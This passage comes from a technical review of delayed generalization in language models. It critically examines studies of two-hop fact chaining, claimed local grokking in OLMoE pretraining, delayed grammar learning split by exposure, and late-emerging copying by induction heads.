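where ‖W‖* is the nuclear norm, which is small when a few patterns account for all the rows. It comes from the same preference for a large margin at a given weight norm that Lyu and colleagues found late in training, and it does not require weight decay. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Michelle's row has to score "Michelle" highly, because of the identity bridge, and "1964" highly, because of her birth year.
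2. Barack's row has to score "Michelle" highly, because of the atomic fact about his wife.
3. The cheapest table reuses Michelle's pattern in Barack's row, which gives "1964" a high score there too.
4. The row for "birth year" raises the scores of all the years, so the sum for (Barack, wife, birth year) puts 1964 on top.

They prove that this works for every two-hop question when there is one relation for each hop and enough entities. Without the identity examples, Barack's row does not favor the right year, and the model fails.

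Lin, Chen and Xu call this solution a shortcut. It links Barack directly to 1964 and works best when Barack leads to only one answer. With several first relations, his row has to point to several answers at once. They found that accuracy was near perfect with one first relation and declined steadily as the number rose to nine, in GPT-2 and in networks modeled on Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. They always used a single second relation. Venuto and Venuto, who got no generalization from the identity bridge alone, used 20 relations that could occur in either position.

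Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy. The list for (Barack, wife) then moved towards the list for Michelle, which looks more like chaining than a shortcut. In a network with small starting weights and two first relations, this shift happened after the network had memorized the atomic facts, and accuracy on two-hop questions rose with it. This delayed generalization fits explanations in which a preference for simple solutions acts slowly. The shift resembles the alignment that Ye and colleagues observed, except that here the training data contained no chained questions.

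Lin, Chen and Xu argue that pretrained models already have something like an identity bridge because they can repeat a word on request. They fine-tuned such models on real facts and then gave them incomplete prompts, such as one asking in which city a novel "was born" without naming its author. When a model answered a two-hop question correctly, it also gave the right city a high probability without the author. They take this as a sign of the direct link. But a model that can chain facts might also supply the missing author, so the test does not show which method the model uses.

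### Chaining in larger models

On questions about real people and places, Balesni and colleagues found that frontier models did worse when they had to answer immediately than when they could write out the steps, and that the difference may shrink as models grow. They controlled for some shortcuts but could not rule out that the models had memorized the answers. Other researchers have examined what happens inside large models:

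- Yang and colleagues, in work that Venuto and Venuto summarize, found that signs of a successful first hop grew stronger with model size, while performance on the second hop hardly changed.
- Biran and colleagues found that a bridge entity often became available too late. When they moved a later layer's list back into an earlier layer, the models corrected up to 66 percent of the questions they had missed.
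- Lindsey and colleagues traced two-hop circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found shortcut circuits beside them, according to Balesni and colleagues.

The second hop was harder, as in the synthetic experiments. All of these measurements predate 2026, so they are poor evidence of how reliable the newest frontier models are.

### Repetition without combinations

Long training on the same facts did not make up for a lack of combinations. Karmim and colleagues trained a network on biographies without combined text, and after about 655 passes it still scored 1 percent on two-hop questions. When Abramov and colleagues trained on their 180 original comparison facts, each step covered the whole dataset at least once. Training accuracy reached 100 percent, but out-of-distribution accuracy showed no delayed rise, even though runs could last 300,000 steps.

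Only the comparison task in *Grokking in the Wild* comes close to meeting the three conditions for grokking, and it did so after the experimenters raised the ratio sixteenfold. The dependence on combinations is much better established, because it appears in both networks trained from scratch and fine-tuned language models, and with both invented English biographies and arbitrary tokens. For a language model that reads most of its text about once, the number of different ways a fact appears probably matters more than how long training continues after the loss levels off.

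None of these studies measured the ratio of chained to atomic facts in real pretraining text. Balesni and colleagues say it is unclear whether such text has the ratio that the synthetic networks needed. Karmim and colleagues add that related facts often occur near each other in long documents, which might take the place of explicit chained sentences. An experiment could test this by training a pretrained model for hundreds of passes on the same invented facts, either scattered across documents or placed in shared ones, while varying the number of chains per fact. If accuracy on unseen chains rose long after the model had learned the individual facts, the model would show the kind of delay that Wang and colleagues found.

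## Reported delays across domains in the pretraining of a 7B model

A language model that reads its training text about once could still generalize late if its scores on related tasks rose long after its loss on that text had leveled off. In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for this in OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion weights whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from throughout pretraining. Li, Fan and Zhou conclude that the model grokked only locally, meaning that it memorized separate groups of pretraining data at different times and generalized from each group after its own delay.

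They also describe internal changes that continue after the loss has leveled off, and these are probably real. The delays are much less certain, because the rules for selecting and grouping the data could produce a similar pattern in a model that improved steadily.

### Dating memorization and generalization

The study covers four domains, each with its own pretraining text and test questions:

| Domain | Pretraining passages | Test questions |
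|---|---|---|
| Math | web pages about mathematics | a large pool of math problems |
| Code | source code | HumanEval+, a programming benchmark |
| Commonsense | books | CommonsenseQA |
| Chemistry | wiki pages containing "Organic Chemistry" | the college chemistry part of the MMLU benchmark |

The procedure went as follows:

1. Li and colleagues took ten checkpoints at roughly equal intervals, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000.
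2. They drew 10,000 passages per domain from the text on which OLMoE was trained. They also give 10,000 as the number of test samples per domain, although HumanEval+ and the chemistry questions are far smaller sets than that.
3. They measured the loss on every passage at every checkpoint and recorded the step from which the passage counted as memorized.
4. They discarded the 10 percent of test questions that OLMoE was most likely to have met in pretraining, according to a detection method called Min-K%++.
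5. They gave each checkpoint light instruction tuning, which is further training on example questions and answers so that a model responds to prompts sensibly. It lasted three epochs and changed only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA.
6. They recorded the step from which each tuned checkpoint answered a test question consistently, with accuracy above 80 percent and at most one later error.
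7. They grouped passages by the step at which they became memorized and questions by the step at which the answers became reliable. A separate network then scored how similar the texts in each pair of groups were, and an algorithm chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

The rule in step 3 has two parts. A passage with loss ℓ(t) at checkpoint t counts as memorized from the earliest checkpoint after which the following always holds:

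ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ

Here T is the final checkpoint, ε is a ceiling on the loss, and δ, set to 0.05, limits how far the loss may still be from its final value.

They illustrate local grokking with four pairs of groups from the math domain. In each pair, the loss on the passages was flat well before accuracy on the questions jumped:

| Passages memorized from step | Questions answered reliably from step | Delay in steps | Share of the text read when the passages qualified |
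|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | 0.5 percent |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 | 11 percent |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 | 22 percent |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 | 34 percent |

The last column is an estimate that assumes OLMoE's pretraining made one pass through the data at a constant rate and ended at the last of the ten checkpoints. If pretraining went on longer, the shares are smaller.

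Li and colleagues infer that harder data take longer both to memorize and to generalize from. They also compared whole domains and found that scores on math and code began to rise only after the model had memorized many more passages than it needed for commonsense and chemistry.

### What "memorized" means here

A memorized passage in this study is not one that the model can recite. Li and colleagues chose ε separately for each domain, in steps of 0.1, so that 20 to 25 percent of the passages would qualify before the final checkpoint. The share of memorized text is therefore something they set in advance. To check how much the choice matters, they varied ε from 1.5 to 2.0 on the chemistry passages. The loss on a passage is an average over its tokens, so these ceilings correspond to a typical probability per token of

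e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 and e^(−2.0) ≈ 0.14

At 14 percent per token, the model would have about a 4 in a billion billion chance of producing a given 20-token sentence word for word. At 99 percent per token, a loss of 0.01, the chance would be 82 percent. A loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is also ordinary for OLMoE. In the plot of training loss against test accuracy, the training loss is between about 1.6 and 1.75, so a passage with an above-average loss could still qualify under a ceiling of 2.0.

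This suggests that the stability condition excludes more passages than the ceiling does. The condition selects any passage on which the model stopped improving, which might be because the passage is repetitive and easy to predict from the start, or because it is full of names and numbers that the model never learned to predict any better. The loss curves in the four pairs are flat because of this selection, since a passage whose loss kept falling would have been placed in a later group or in none.

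The condition also depends on hindsight, because whether a passage counts as memorized at step 125,000 depends on its loss at the final checkpoint. This matters for the study's practical claim that developers can monitor generalization during pretraining with almost no extra computation. Li and colleagues computed their monitoring measures on memorized passages, which a developer could not yet identify in the middle of a training run. A rule that used only past checkpoints might work as well, but they did not test one.

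The greatest difficulty is that the model had not yet trained on most of the passages in the early groups. By the estimate in the table, only about one in 200 of the passages that qualified at step 5,000 had appeared in training by then. Li and colleagues still call such passages memorized, and they attribute the low loss to the model combining what it learned elsewhere. But text the model has not trained on is held-out data for next-token prediction. If the loss on a passage reaches its lowest point before the model trains on it, the model has generalized to that passage without memorizing it. The first group in the table is therefore mostly an example of early generalization, followed by success on a different task.

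Muckatira and colleagues similarly criticize the study for defining grokking by training loss alone, without a validation split like theirs, which divides grammar items into exposed and unexposed ones. An alternative for OLMoE would be to compare the loss on passages the model has already trained on with the loss on similar passages it has not yet trained on. A gap between the two would measure memorization directly, and if the gap later closed, that would be much closer to grokking in the strict sense.

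### The delay between paired groups

The grouping also produces the sudden rise in test accuracy. Suppose a model learns to answer 1,000 questions at a steady rate over ten checkpoints and never forgets an answer. Its overall accuracy rises by 10 points per checkpoint. If an experimenter groups the questions by the checkpoint at which the model first got them right, the accuracy of the fifth group is 0 percent at the fourth checkpoint and 100 percent at the fifth. Every other group jumps in the same way.

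Li and colleagues allow one later error, so their curves need not be quite this sharp, but the same principle applies. An earlier version of the study, *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), describes accuracy that stays near chance for a long time and then rises abruptly to perfect generalization. This matches the near-chance condition for grokking, but grouping questions by the date of first reliable success would produce this pattern whatever the model did. The groups also exclude questions that the model never answered reliably.

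The grouping does not determine how long the delay is, but the pairing also restricts that. In a complete one-to-one pairing, the average delay equals the average date of the question groups minus the average date of the passage groups, whichever groups the algorithm pairs. If both sides have one group at every checkpoint, the two averages are the same and the average delay is zero. The delays of the four pairs in the table add up to 1,340,000 steps, so in that case the delays of the remaining pairs would have to add up to −1,340,000 steps, and some questions would have been answered reliably before the matching passages qualified. Li and colleagues do not say how many groups each side had, and they show only these four pairs. They say they concentrated on passages memorized early because these leave more checkpoints for observing what follows. But early passages also have the most room for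 a positive delay, and a group that qualifies at the first checkpoint cannot have a negative one.

Random pairing would not explain everything in the table, however. The question groups come in the same order as the passage groups, which four randomly chosen groups would do only one time in 24. The delays also grow, whereas random pairing would on average make them shrink, because later passage groups have fewer checkpoints after them. This is the best evidence in the table that the pairing has some meaning, although it comes from four pairs in one domain. The pattern may reflect difficulty alone, since a model probably takes longer to learn both to predict advanced mathematical text and to solve advanced problems, without one causing the other.

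The similarity scores might also carry little information. Each score is an average over all the texts in two groups from the same domain, and averages over hundreds of mathematical passages are likely to be close to each other, in which case tiny differences decide the pairing. It would help to pair the groups at random many times and see how often the delays grow as they do in the table.

Li and colleagues were also more cautious about whole domains in the earlier version. They wrote that accuracy in some domains rose early and then declined, well before many passages had converged, and that the number of converged passages did not reliably predict when the model would generalize. In the final version, they wrote that benchmark scores typically follow memorization after a lag. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the final one allows for unstable scores early on, but the earlier one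 shows more clearly how loosely benchmark scores are connected to memorization.

### Routing pathways

The second half of the study examines what changes inside the model after the loss levels off. Part of OLMoE's computation is easy to observe because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through the same MLP in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a weight for each token. Only the experts with the highest weights process the token. An input's routing pathway is the sequence of experts it uses across OLMoE's 16 layers.

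Li and colleagues give each passage a single pathway. In each layer, they average the routing weights over all the tokens of the passage, rank the experts, and keep the highest-ranked ones until their weights add up to more than 0.7. Here are two invented pathways through three layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 12, 4, 31 | 7, 20 | 9, 15 |
| Passage B | 12, 31 | 7, 20 | 9, 48 |

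The first measure, pathway distance, is the edit distance between two passages' pathways, meaning the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one pathway into the other. Deleting expert 4 and replacing expert 15 with expert 48 turns A into B, so their distance is 2. A falling average distance means that passages increasingly use the same experts in the same order.

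Li and colleagues join the expert numbers into a string, and it is unclear whether they then compare whole numbers or single characters, which could affect their results. If they compare characters, the distance in the example is 4. Replacing expert 15 with expert 14 would then count as one edit and replacing it with expert 48 as two, although the two replacements should count equally because the numbers are only labels.

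The second measure, pathway consistency, describes a single passage. The router in each layer holds a list of numbers for every expert and compares it with the incoming token to compute the weights. Averaging these lists, weighted by how much the passage uses each expert, gives a summary e_ℓ of its routing in layer ℓ. The measure compares the summaries of neighboring layers by cosine similarity. For L layers it is

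C = 1 − (1/(L−1)) × Σ [ cos(e_ℓ, e_ℓ₊₁) / (largest such cosine for the passage) ]

where the sum runs over the L − 1 pairs of neighboring layers. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.)

The division by the largest cosine has an odd effect, which three invented passages in a three-layer network show:

| Cosine between layers 1 and 2 | Cosine between layers 2 and 3 | C |
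|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

The first passage has very similar routing in all three layers and the second has almost unrelated routing, yet they get the same score. C therefore measures how even the transitions are, not how smooth they are.

The formula also conflicts with the reported results. A higher C means less even routing, and Li and colleagues write that higher values indicate "more erratic transitions". But they report that C rises with test accuracy, which they interpret as a sign of more coherent routing. Both the earlier and final versions contain this conflict. The simplest explanation is that the "1 −" does not belong in the formula, or that they plotted the similarity itself. Either would make the results consistent with the text.

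This is harder to settle because the axis labels are probably swapped in the plot that relates both measures to accuracy. There, pathway distance runs from 0.30 to 0.32 and consistency from 680 to 690, but in the plots that follow OLMoE's whole pathways over training, consistency is a fraction and distance is in the hundreds. If the table of correlations has the same swap, the formula for C would agree with the results after all, but pathway distance would rise with accuracy, contradicting the study's main finding. Rerunning the code on the public checkpoints would show which reading is correct.

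### Changes after the loss levels off

Li and colleagues report that pathway distance is low early in pretraining, rises as the model memorizes passages, then falls even though the loss on those passages stays flat. The distance falls most steeply in the early layers and increases in the last layer. They conclude that the model finds computations that related inputs can share, and keeps some flexibility for specific tasks in its final layers.

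Across all four domains, the plotted distance stays between roughly 525 and 555, so it falls by about 5 percent at most. Passages in the same domain still take very different routes at the end. In the abstract, Li and colleagues describe pathways that start out random and specific to each input and become structured, but in their detailed account most inputs follow nearly identical routes at the start. The pathways then separate before moving a little closer together.

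The distance could also shrink because of a general change in routing, unrelated to the content of the passages. Mixture-of-experts models usually train with a load-balancing term, which pushes the router to spread tokens across the experts. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues measured the distance between math passages and code passages, which fluctuated between checkpoints without a consistent downward trend. They also compared 141,530 pairs of passages and found a weak correlation of 0.24 between pathway distance and routing entropy, which is high when the weights are spread evenly over the experts. A correlation of 0.24 means that entropy accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in distance.

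These controls make it unlikely that all routing simply converged. They do not connect the change to memorization, because a model that gradually learned to tell topics apart would also begin to route passages on the same topic alike, whether or not it had memorized them. Testing this would require a control set of passages from the same domain that never qualified as memorized. Li and colleagues do not show one, and their results suggest that it might look similar, because they report that consistency improves over all the data, not only in the groups that had qualified.

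In their robustness checks, the distance fell whether they kept experts up to 50, 60, 70 or 80 percent of the routing weight, and for every ε from 1.5 to 2.0 and every δ from 0.03 to 0.05. This answers the objection that they picked convenient thresholds. But if the distance falls however memorization is defined, the fall may have little to do with memorization.

The plots also show different groups of passages for each measure. The pathway distance plot shows passages that qualified at steps 125,000 and 245,000, while the consistency plot shows passages that qualified at steps 490,000 and 615,000. The paper gives no reason for the change. If memorization triggers the reorganization, the fall should begin later in groups that qualify later. The trend lines cannot show whether it does or whether it begins at the same time in all groups, because the paper fits each line only from the step at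 which its group qualified.

### A theorem about fixed routing

Li and colleagues support the link between shared pathways and generalization with a theorem about a one-layer mixture-of-experts model. Its output is the sum of the experts' outputs, each multiplied by a routing weight g_k(x) for input x. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The routing weights are fixed, and only the experts train.
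- The experts stay close to their random starting weights, as in the lazy regime that Kumar and colleagues described.
- The training answers are the true answers plus random noise with variance σ².

Similarity between two inputs then depends on whether they use the same experts and on whether those experts treat them alike. In the table H of similarities between all n training inputs, the entry for inputs i and j is

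H_ij = Σ_k g_k(x_i) g_k(x_j) K_k(x_i, x_j)

where K_k measures how alike expert k treats the two inputs. With probability at least 1 − p, the error on new examples satisfies

error ≤ (C₁λ²/n) × yᵀ(H + λI)⁻²y + C₂σ² × [d + ln(1/p)]/n

Here y is the list of training answers, λ is the strength of a penalty on weight changes, I is the identity matrix, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term measures the model's error in fitting the true pattern, and the second measures the error caused by noise. The effective dimension d is the trace of H(H + λI)⁻¹, roughly the number of independent patterns the model can fit. Li and colleagues argue that d falls sharply when routing becomes structured, which lowers the bound.

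Consider three training inputs and λ = 1. In one model, each input uses its own expert, so H has 9 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. In the other, all three share an expert that treats them identically, so every entry of H is 9:

| | Separate experts | One shared expert |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension d | 2.7 | 0.96 |
| yᵀ(H + λI)⁻²y if the answers are 1, 1, 1 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| yᵀ(H + λI)⁻²y if the answers are 1, −1, 0 | 0.02 | 2 |

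Sharing an expert reduces d by almost two thirds. The first term of the bound also shrinks if the inputs need the same answer, but it grows a hundredfold if they need different answers, because the model can no longer distinguish them. The theorem therefore favors shared pathways only for inputs that should get similar answers, which is a reasonable description of generalization. This means a falling pathway distance is not good in itself.

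A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes fixed routing, although it is meant to explain a process in which routing changes during training. In an appendix, Li and colleagues measured how much the changes to different kinds of weights in OLMoE slowed from early to late training. The router weights slowed most, with a score of 0.151 against 0.083 for attention and 0.063 for the experts. Fixed routing is therefore probably a better approximation late in training than early on, but the falling pathway distance shows that the routing was still changing. The theorem also leaves out the learning of new features, which ends the delay according to Kumar and colleagues. It compares models with different frozen routers and does not describe one model passing from memorization to generalization. Because it covers only a single layer, it also doesn't apply to consistency between layers.

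They also ran a small experiment to connect pathway distance with effective dimension, using a one-layer model with 16 experts and artificial clusters of points. Each run used a different frozen random router, and runs with a larger average distance had a larger effective dimension. This confirms that the two quantities are related across fixed routers, but not that either predicts when a model generalizes.

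### Correlations from a handful of checkpoints

The claim that the measures can monitor generalization rests on their correlation with test accuracy across checkpoints. Li and colleagues report these values for the Pearson correlation, which is 1 or −1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line:

| Measure | Math | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
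| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Training loss, moving average | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The pathway measures do much better than the losses. But these correlations cover only the checkpoints after accuracy in each domain had begun its sustained rise, and there were very few of them. They do not state the number in the final version, but the rank correlations in the same table reveal it. A rank correlation, or Spearman correlation, replaces the values by their ranks before comparing them. For n checkpoints with distinct values, the squared deviations of the ranks from their average add up to

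S = n(n² − 1)/12

If two checkpoints tie on accuracy and the two orders otherwise agree perfectly, S falls by 0.5 for accuracy only, and the rank correlation is √((S − 0.5)/S):

| Checkpoints | S | Rank correlation with one tie | Where the value appears for pathway consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.9487 | math, chemistry |
| 5 | 10 | 0.9747 | commonsense |
| 6 | 17.5 | 0.9856 | code |

The match to four decimals is hard to explain otherwise, though five checkpoints with two ties would also give 0.9487. In the earlier version, Li and colleagues mention five checkpoints for the plot of these relationships. For code, the pathway distance correlation of −0.9276 fits six checkpoints with one tie and one pair of neighbors in the wrong order, but the rank correlations of the losses fit five checkpoints and not six, so the rows of that column may not cover the same data.

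With four to six points, any two quantities that each drift in one direction will correlate strongly. The selection ensured that accuracy was rising in this window. If accuracy never fell and only two points tied, its rank correlation with the number of training steps would be 0.9487, 0.9747 or 0.9856 for four, five or six points, exactly the values for pathway consistency. Li and colleagues did not include the step number as a baseline, so the table does not show whether the pathway measures add any information beyond how long the model has trained.

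The correlations for loss show how easily a high value arises. In chemistry, training loss has a rank correlation of 0.9487 with accuracy. That is as high as the correlation for consistency, but it has the wrong sign, since a lower loss should accompany better performance. Li and colleagues take this as proof that loss is a misleading guide to generalization, which may be true, but four or five checkpoints are too few to tell a misleading signal from noise. Validation loss was unlikely to correlate with anything, because it varies only between about 2.695 and 2.700 in their plot.

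### Instruction tuning and a second model

Test accuracy in these comparisons was measured on tuned models, so, as Muckatira and colleagues point out, it is unclear whether pretraining alone produced the changes. A checkpoint that had just begun to represent mathematics usefully might gain much more from three epochs of math exercises than one that had not. A late rise in accuracy would then show when the model became easier to tune, which may not be when it could solve the problems without tuning. Li and colleagues reply that doubling the rank of the added weights from 32 to 64 left the commonsense correlations almost unchanged. This shows that those correlations depend little on rank, but both versions were tuned, so it doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning.

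Better evidence against this objection comes from a second model, nanoMoE, which has 55 million weights and was trained from scratch on about 25 billion tokens of web text. It was tested on four commonsense benchmarks without any tuning. After passages qualified as memorized, pathway distance again fell and consistency rose, and both measures had absolute correlations with accuracy between 0.81 and 1. This suggests that the changes in routing are neither peculiar to OLMoE nor a result of instruction tuning.

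This is weaker evidence for a delay. The plotted loss of the memorized groups falls to about 2.2, a probability of about 11 percent per token, so these passages were even further from being stored word for word. One group qualified as memorized at step 45,000 of 50,000, which leaves two checkpoints to establish a trend. The rank correlations are all multiples of 0.1, as they would be if computed from five checkpoints without ties, although the model had ten. On one benchmark, the Pearson correlation with pathway distance is −1.0000. Test scores rarely fall so exactly on a line, so the value may be an error. Li and colleagues also report no accuracies for this model. A network this small may score little above chance on the benchmark questions, and the correlations would then mostly reflect noise.

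Li and colleagues could not repeat their main analysis at the same scale because, they say, OLMoE was the only large mixture-of-experts model with a full public set of pretraining checkpoints. They instead cite their related work on finished models such as DeepSeekMoE and Qwen3-MoE, where encouraging similar pathways for related inputs improved performance. Because these were interventions, they give better evidence than correlations do that shared routing helps a model generalize. But they took place after pretraining, so they don't show whether generalization during pretraining comes late.

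## Delayed grammar, copying and fact recall in smaller language models

OLMoE's delays are hard to interpret partly because its developers did not design its training as an experiment. Researchers who train their own, much smaller language models can control the training text and decide which examples count as new. They have found late learning of grammar, copying and facts, but the delays differ in kind, and three patterns are easy to confuse:

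| Pattern | Performance on the training data | Performance on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking in the strict sense | saturates early | stays near chance on the same task, then rises much later |
| Loss plateau | stalls, then improves suddenly | stalls and improves at the same time |
| Familiarity lag | may still be improving | improves first on examples that resemble the training text and later on others |

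Unlike in grokking, a network on a loss plateau does not yet fit that part of the data. A familiarity lag can occur in a model that is improving steadily at everything, as long as some examples are easier than others.

### Splitting a grammar test by exposure

Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on C4, a collection of English web pages. Each model trained for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens. They saved a copy of each model every 100 steps, and trained the 60-million-weight model three times from different random starting points. They tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammar tasks. Each item pairs an acceptable sentence with a nearly identical unacceptable one, and the model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

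They divided the pairs by whether the model's training text contained the key words. For "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", the procedure goes as follows:

1. Find the word that differs ("sketch" or "sketches") and the earlier word that determines which form is right ("this").
2. Take the shortest span that contains both, which gives "this sketch" and "this sketches".
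3. Search the text from all 2,000 steps for these phrases, ignoring capital letters. If either appears word for word, the pair is exposed. Otherwise it is unexposed.
4. Measure accuracy on the exposed and unexposed pairs separately at every saved copy of the model.

Either phrase is enough for a pair to count as exposed, so a sentence beginning "this sketches out the plan" would count even though it doesn't show that "this sketch" is correct. The search also covers the whole run, so a pair counts as exposed from the start even if neither phrase appears until step 1,900.

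If t(τ) is the first saved step at which a group's accuracy reaches a threshold τ, the lag is

Δt(τ) = t_unexposed(τ) − t_exposed(τ)

Muckatira and colleagues set τ at 80 percent, which is 60 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

Most of the 67 tasks were unsuitable for this measurement. They dropped 19 on which the models did well almost immediately, 27 on which they never reached 80 percent, and six in which the grammatical contrast spans the whole sentence. Of the other 15, some had fewer than 100 exposed pairs, and on others accuracy on the unexposed pairs never reached 80 percent. (They report dropping four tasks for the first of these reasons, but their table lists six.) Six tasks remained:

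| Task, with an acceptable phrase | Exposed and unexposed pairs | Lag in steps, three runs | Step at which exposed pairs reached 80 percent, first run | Accuracy on unexposed pairs at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun 1: "this sketch" | 873 and 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 500 | 70 percent |
| Subject and verb 1: "Paula references" | 383 and 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 100 | 54 percent |
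| Subject and verb 2: "students perform" | 476 and 524 | 300, 900, not reached | 500 | 68 percent |
| Irregular past forms: "the mushroom went" | 234 and 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 300 | 68 percent |
| "There" with a raising verb: "there is soon to" | 254 and 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 900 | below 75 percent |
| Determiner and noun 2 | 883 and 117 | 0, 0, 0 | not given | not given |

The last two columns combine several of the paper's tables. The paper gives the step at which the unexposed pairs reached each threshold in one run. This must be the first run, because the lags in the other two do not fit those steps. Subtracting the lag gives the step for the exposed pairs.

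To check whether group sizes alone could explain the lag, the researchers shuffled each task's pairs into two groups of the same sizes 1,000 times and measured the lag each time. In 8 of the 14 measurable runs on the first five tasks, no random split produced as long a lag as the real one. Only the 100-step lag on determiners and nouns was easy to match, and 86 random splits did so. The researchers then left out the sixth task, which never showed a lag. Because they chose the final five tasks partly for showing a lag, the result should be reported as five of six eligible tasks.

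### Exposure or ease

The random splits rule out group size as the explanation, but they do not control for word frequency. Phrases made of frequent words are more likely to appear in 200 million tokens, and frequent words are easier to learn. The split may also favor the exposed pairs more directly, because the acceptable phrase is more likely to appear in the text when it uses the more common form of a word. A model that knew only word frequencies would get many pairs of this kind right. It would do worse on the unexposed pairs, where the acceptable form is more often the rarer one.

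In the first run, accuracy on exposed pairs in the first subject-verb task reached 80 percent by step 100, the earliest saved copy. The training loss was then 7.59, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 2,000 per token, and the model had read only a twentieth of its training text. It had probably not yet met many of the phrases that made those pairs exposed. On the first determiner-noun task, accuracy on unexposed pairs was 21 percent at step 100 and 17 percent at step 200, far below chance, so the model was consistently choosing the wrong form. Both results could come from a preference for more common words but not from memorized phrases.

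Muckatira and colleagues cite a finding that word frequency has little effect on grammar tests in fully trained models, but this is weak evidence about a model at step 500. A better test would be to delete a random half of the exposed phrases from the training text and retrain. If exposure itself matters, accuracy should rise later on the deleted half than on the remaining half.

Even if exposure causes the lag, the pattern is not grokking in the strict sense. The training loss was still falling, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000, and even that final loss is equivalent to a probability of only about 2 percent for each correct token. In the first run, only the first subject-verb task had unexposed accuracy near chance when accuracy on the exposed pairs reached 80 percent. The lags are also short, since 500 steps is about 50 million tokens, and the study ran for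 only 2,000 steps, so it cannot show what happens later in pretraining. Muckatira and colleagues call the result an analogue of grokking, but it is best described as a familiarity lag.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. On most tasks, the 35-million-weight model reached 80 percent on unexposed pairs earlier than the 130-million-weight one. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that its smaller capacity may have forced it to find general patterns sooner. However, they trained the largest model with half the learning rate of the others, which could also explain the difference.

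### Shorter codes and more dimensions

Muckatira and colleagues also looked for compression, which many researchers associate with generalization. Their first measure was code length, the number of bits needed to encode a phrase using the model's predictions:

L = −Σ log₂ p(token | the tokens before it)

A two-token phrase whose tokens have probabilities of 1/1,024 and 1/64 has a code length of 10 + 6 = 16 bits. If the probabilities rise to 1/64 and 1/8, the code length falls to 9 bits. The code length of acceptable phrases from unexposed pairs fell mostly between step 100 and the step at which accuracy on those pairs reached 80 percent, then changed little.

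Their second measure was the number of dimensions in which the model represents the grammatical contrast. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal list of numbers for the unacceptable sentence from its list for the acceptable one. They stacked these differences into a table, computed its singular values (the strength of each independent direction), and rescaled them to shares s that add up to one. The effective rank is

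exp(−Σ s ln s)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while one share of 97 percent and three of 1 percent each give about 1.2. On all five tasks, effective rank was higher after the delay than at step 100.

So the model encoded the phrases more compactly, while its representations of the contrast spread over more directions. Whether generalization came with compression depends on the measure. In Fan and colleagues' image experiments, the rank of a layer's outputs fell as test accuracy rose, but they measured whole representations, not differences between paired sentences.

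Neither change is clearly specific to grammar. About three quarters of the fall in training loss had happened by step 600, so the code length of almost any English phrase would probably have fallen on a similar schedule. The differences between paired sentences also reflect the meanings of the words that differ, so a rising rank could mean the model was learning more about individual words. The attention results are easier to connect to grammar. On the first determiner-noun task, attention from the noun to the determiner rose by 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, in one early-layer head. On the other four tasks, the largest increases were in later layers.

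### Copying text from earlier in the passage

If a passage contains "Delia Crane" and later the word "Delia", a language model can predict "Crane" by copying it from earlier in the passage. The components that do this are called induction heads, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that they play a major role in how models learn from their context in general. The copying takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head passes information about each token to the position after it, so the model's representation at "Crane" includes the fact that "Delia" came before. At the second "Delia", the later head uses this information to locate "Crane" and copy it to the output.

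In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens of mixed text and found that the models learned to copy well after their training loss leveled off. Each test input consisted of 50 different strings of random tokens, each about 18 tokens long, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to supply the last six tokens of that string, which it could do only by copying because the tokens were random. Training loss leveled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and jumped at 15 billion.

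The delay is between the fall in overall loss on ordinary text and the rise in accuracy at copying random strings. These are different tasks, and Lv and colleagues concede that the training loss does not saturate as it does in standard grokking, because it can keep falling as other abilities improve. They instead measure saturation with the in-context learning score, which compares how well a model predicts tokens late and early in a passage. The score settled at −0.5 nats after about 4,000 steps, or 1.85 billion tokens, long before copying accuracy rose, and they infer that copying had saturated on the training data. But the score also improves when a model uses the topic or style of a passage, so a stable score does not show that the model was already copying well.

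The jump may also look sharper than the underlying change, because an answer counts as correct only if the model copies all six tokens of the ending. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it copies the whole ending with probability q⁶, which is about 2 percent for q = 0.5, 26 percent for q = 0.8 and 74 percent for q = 0.95.

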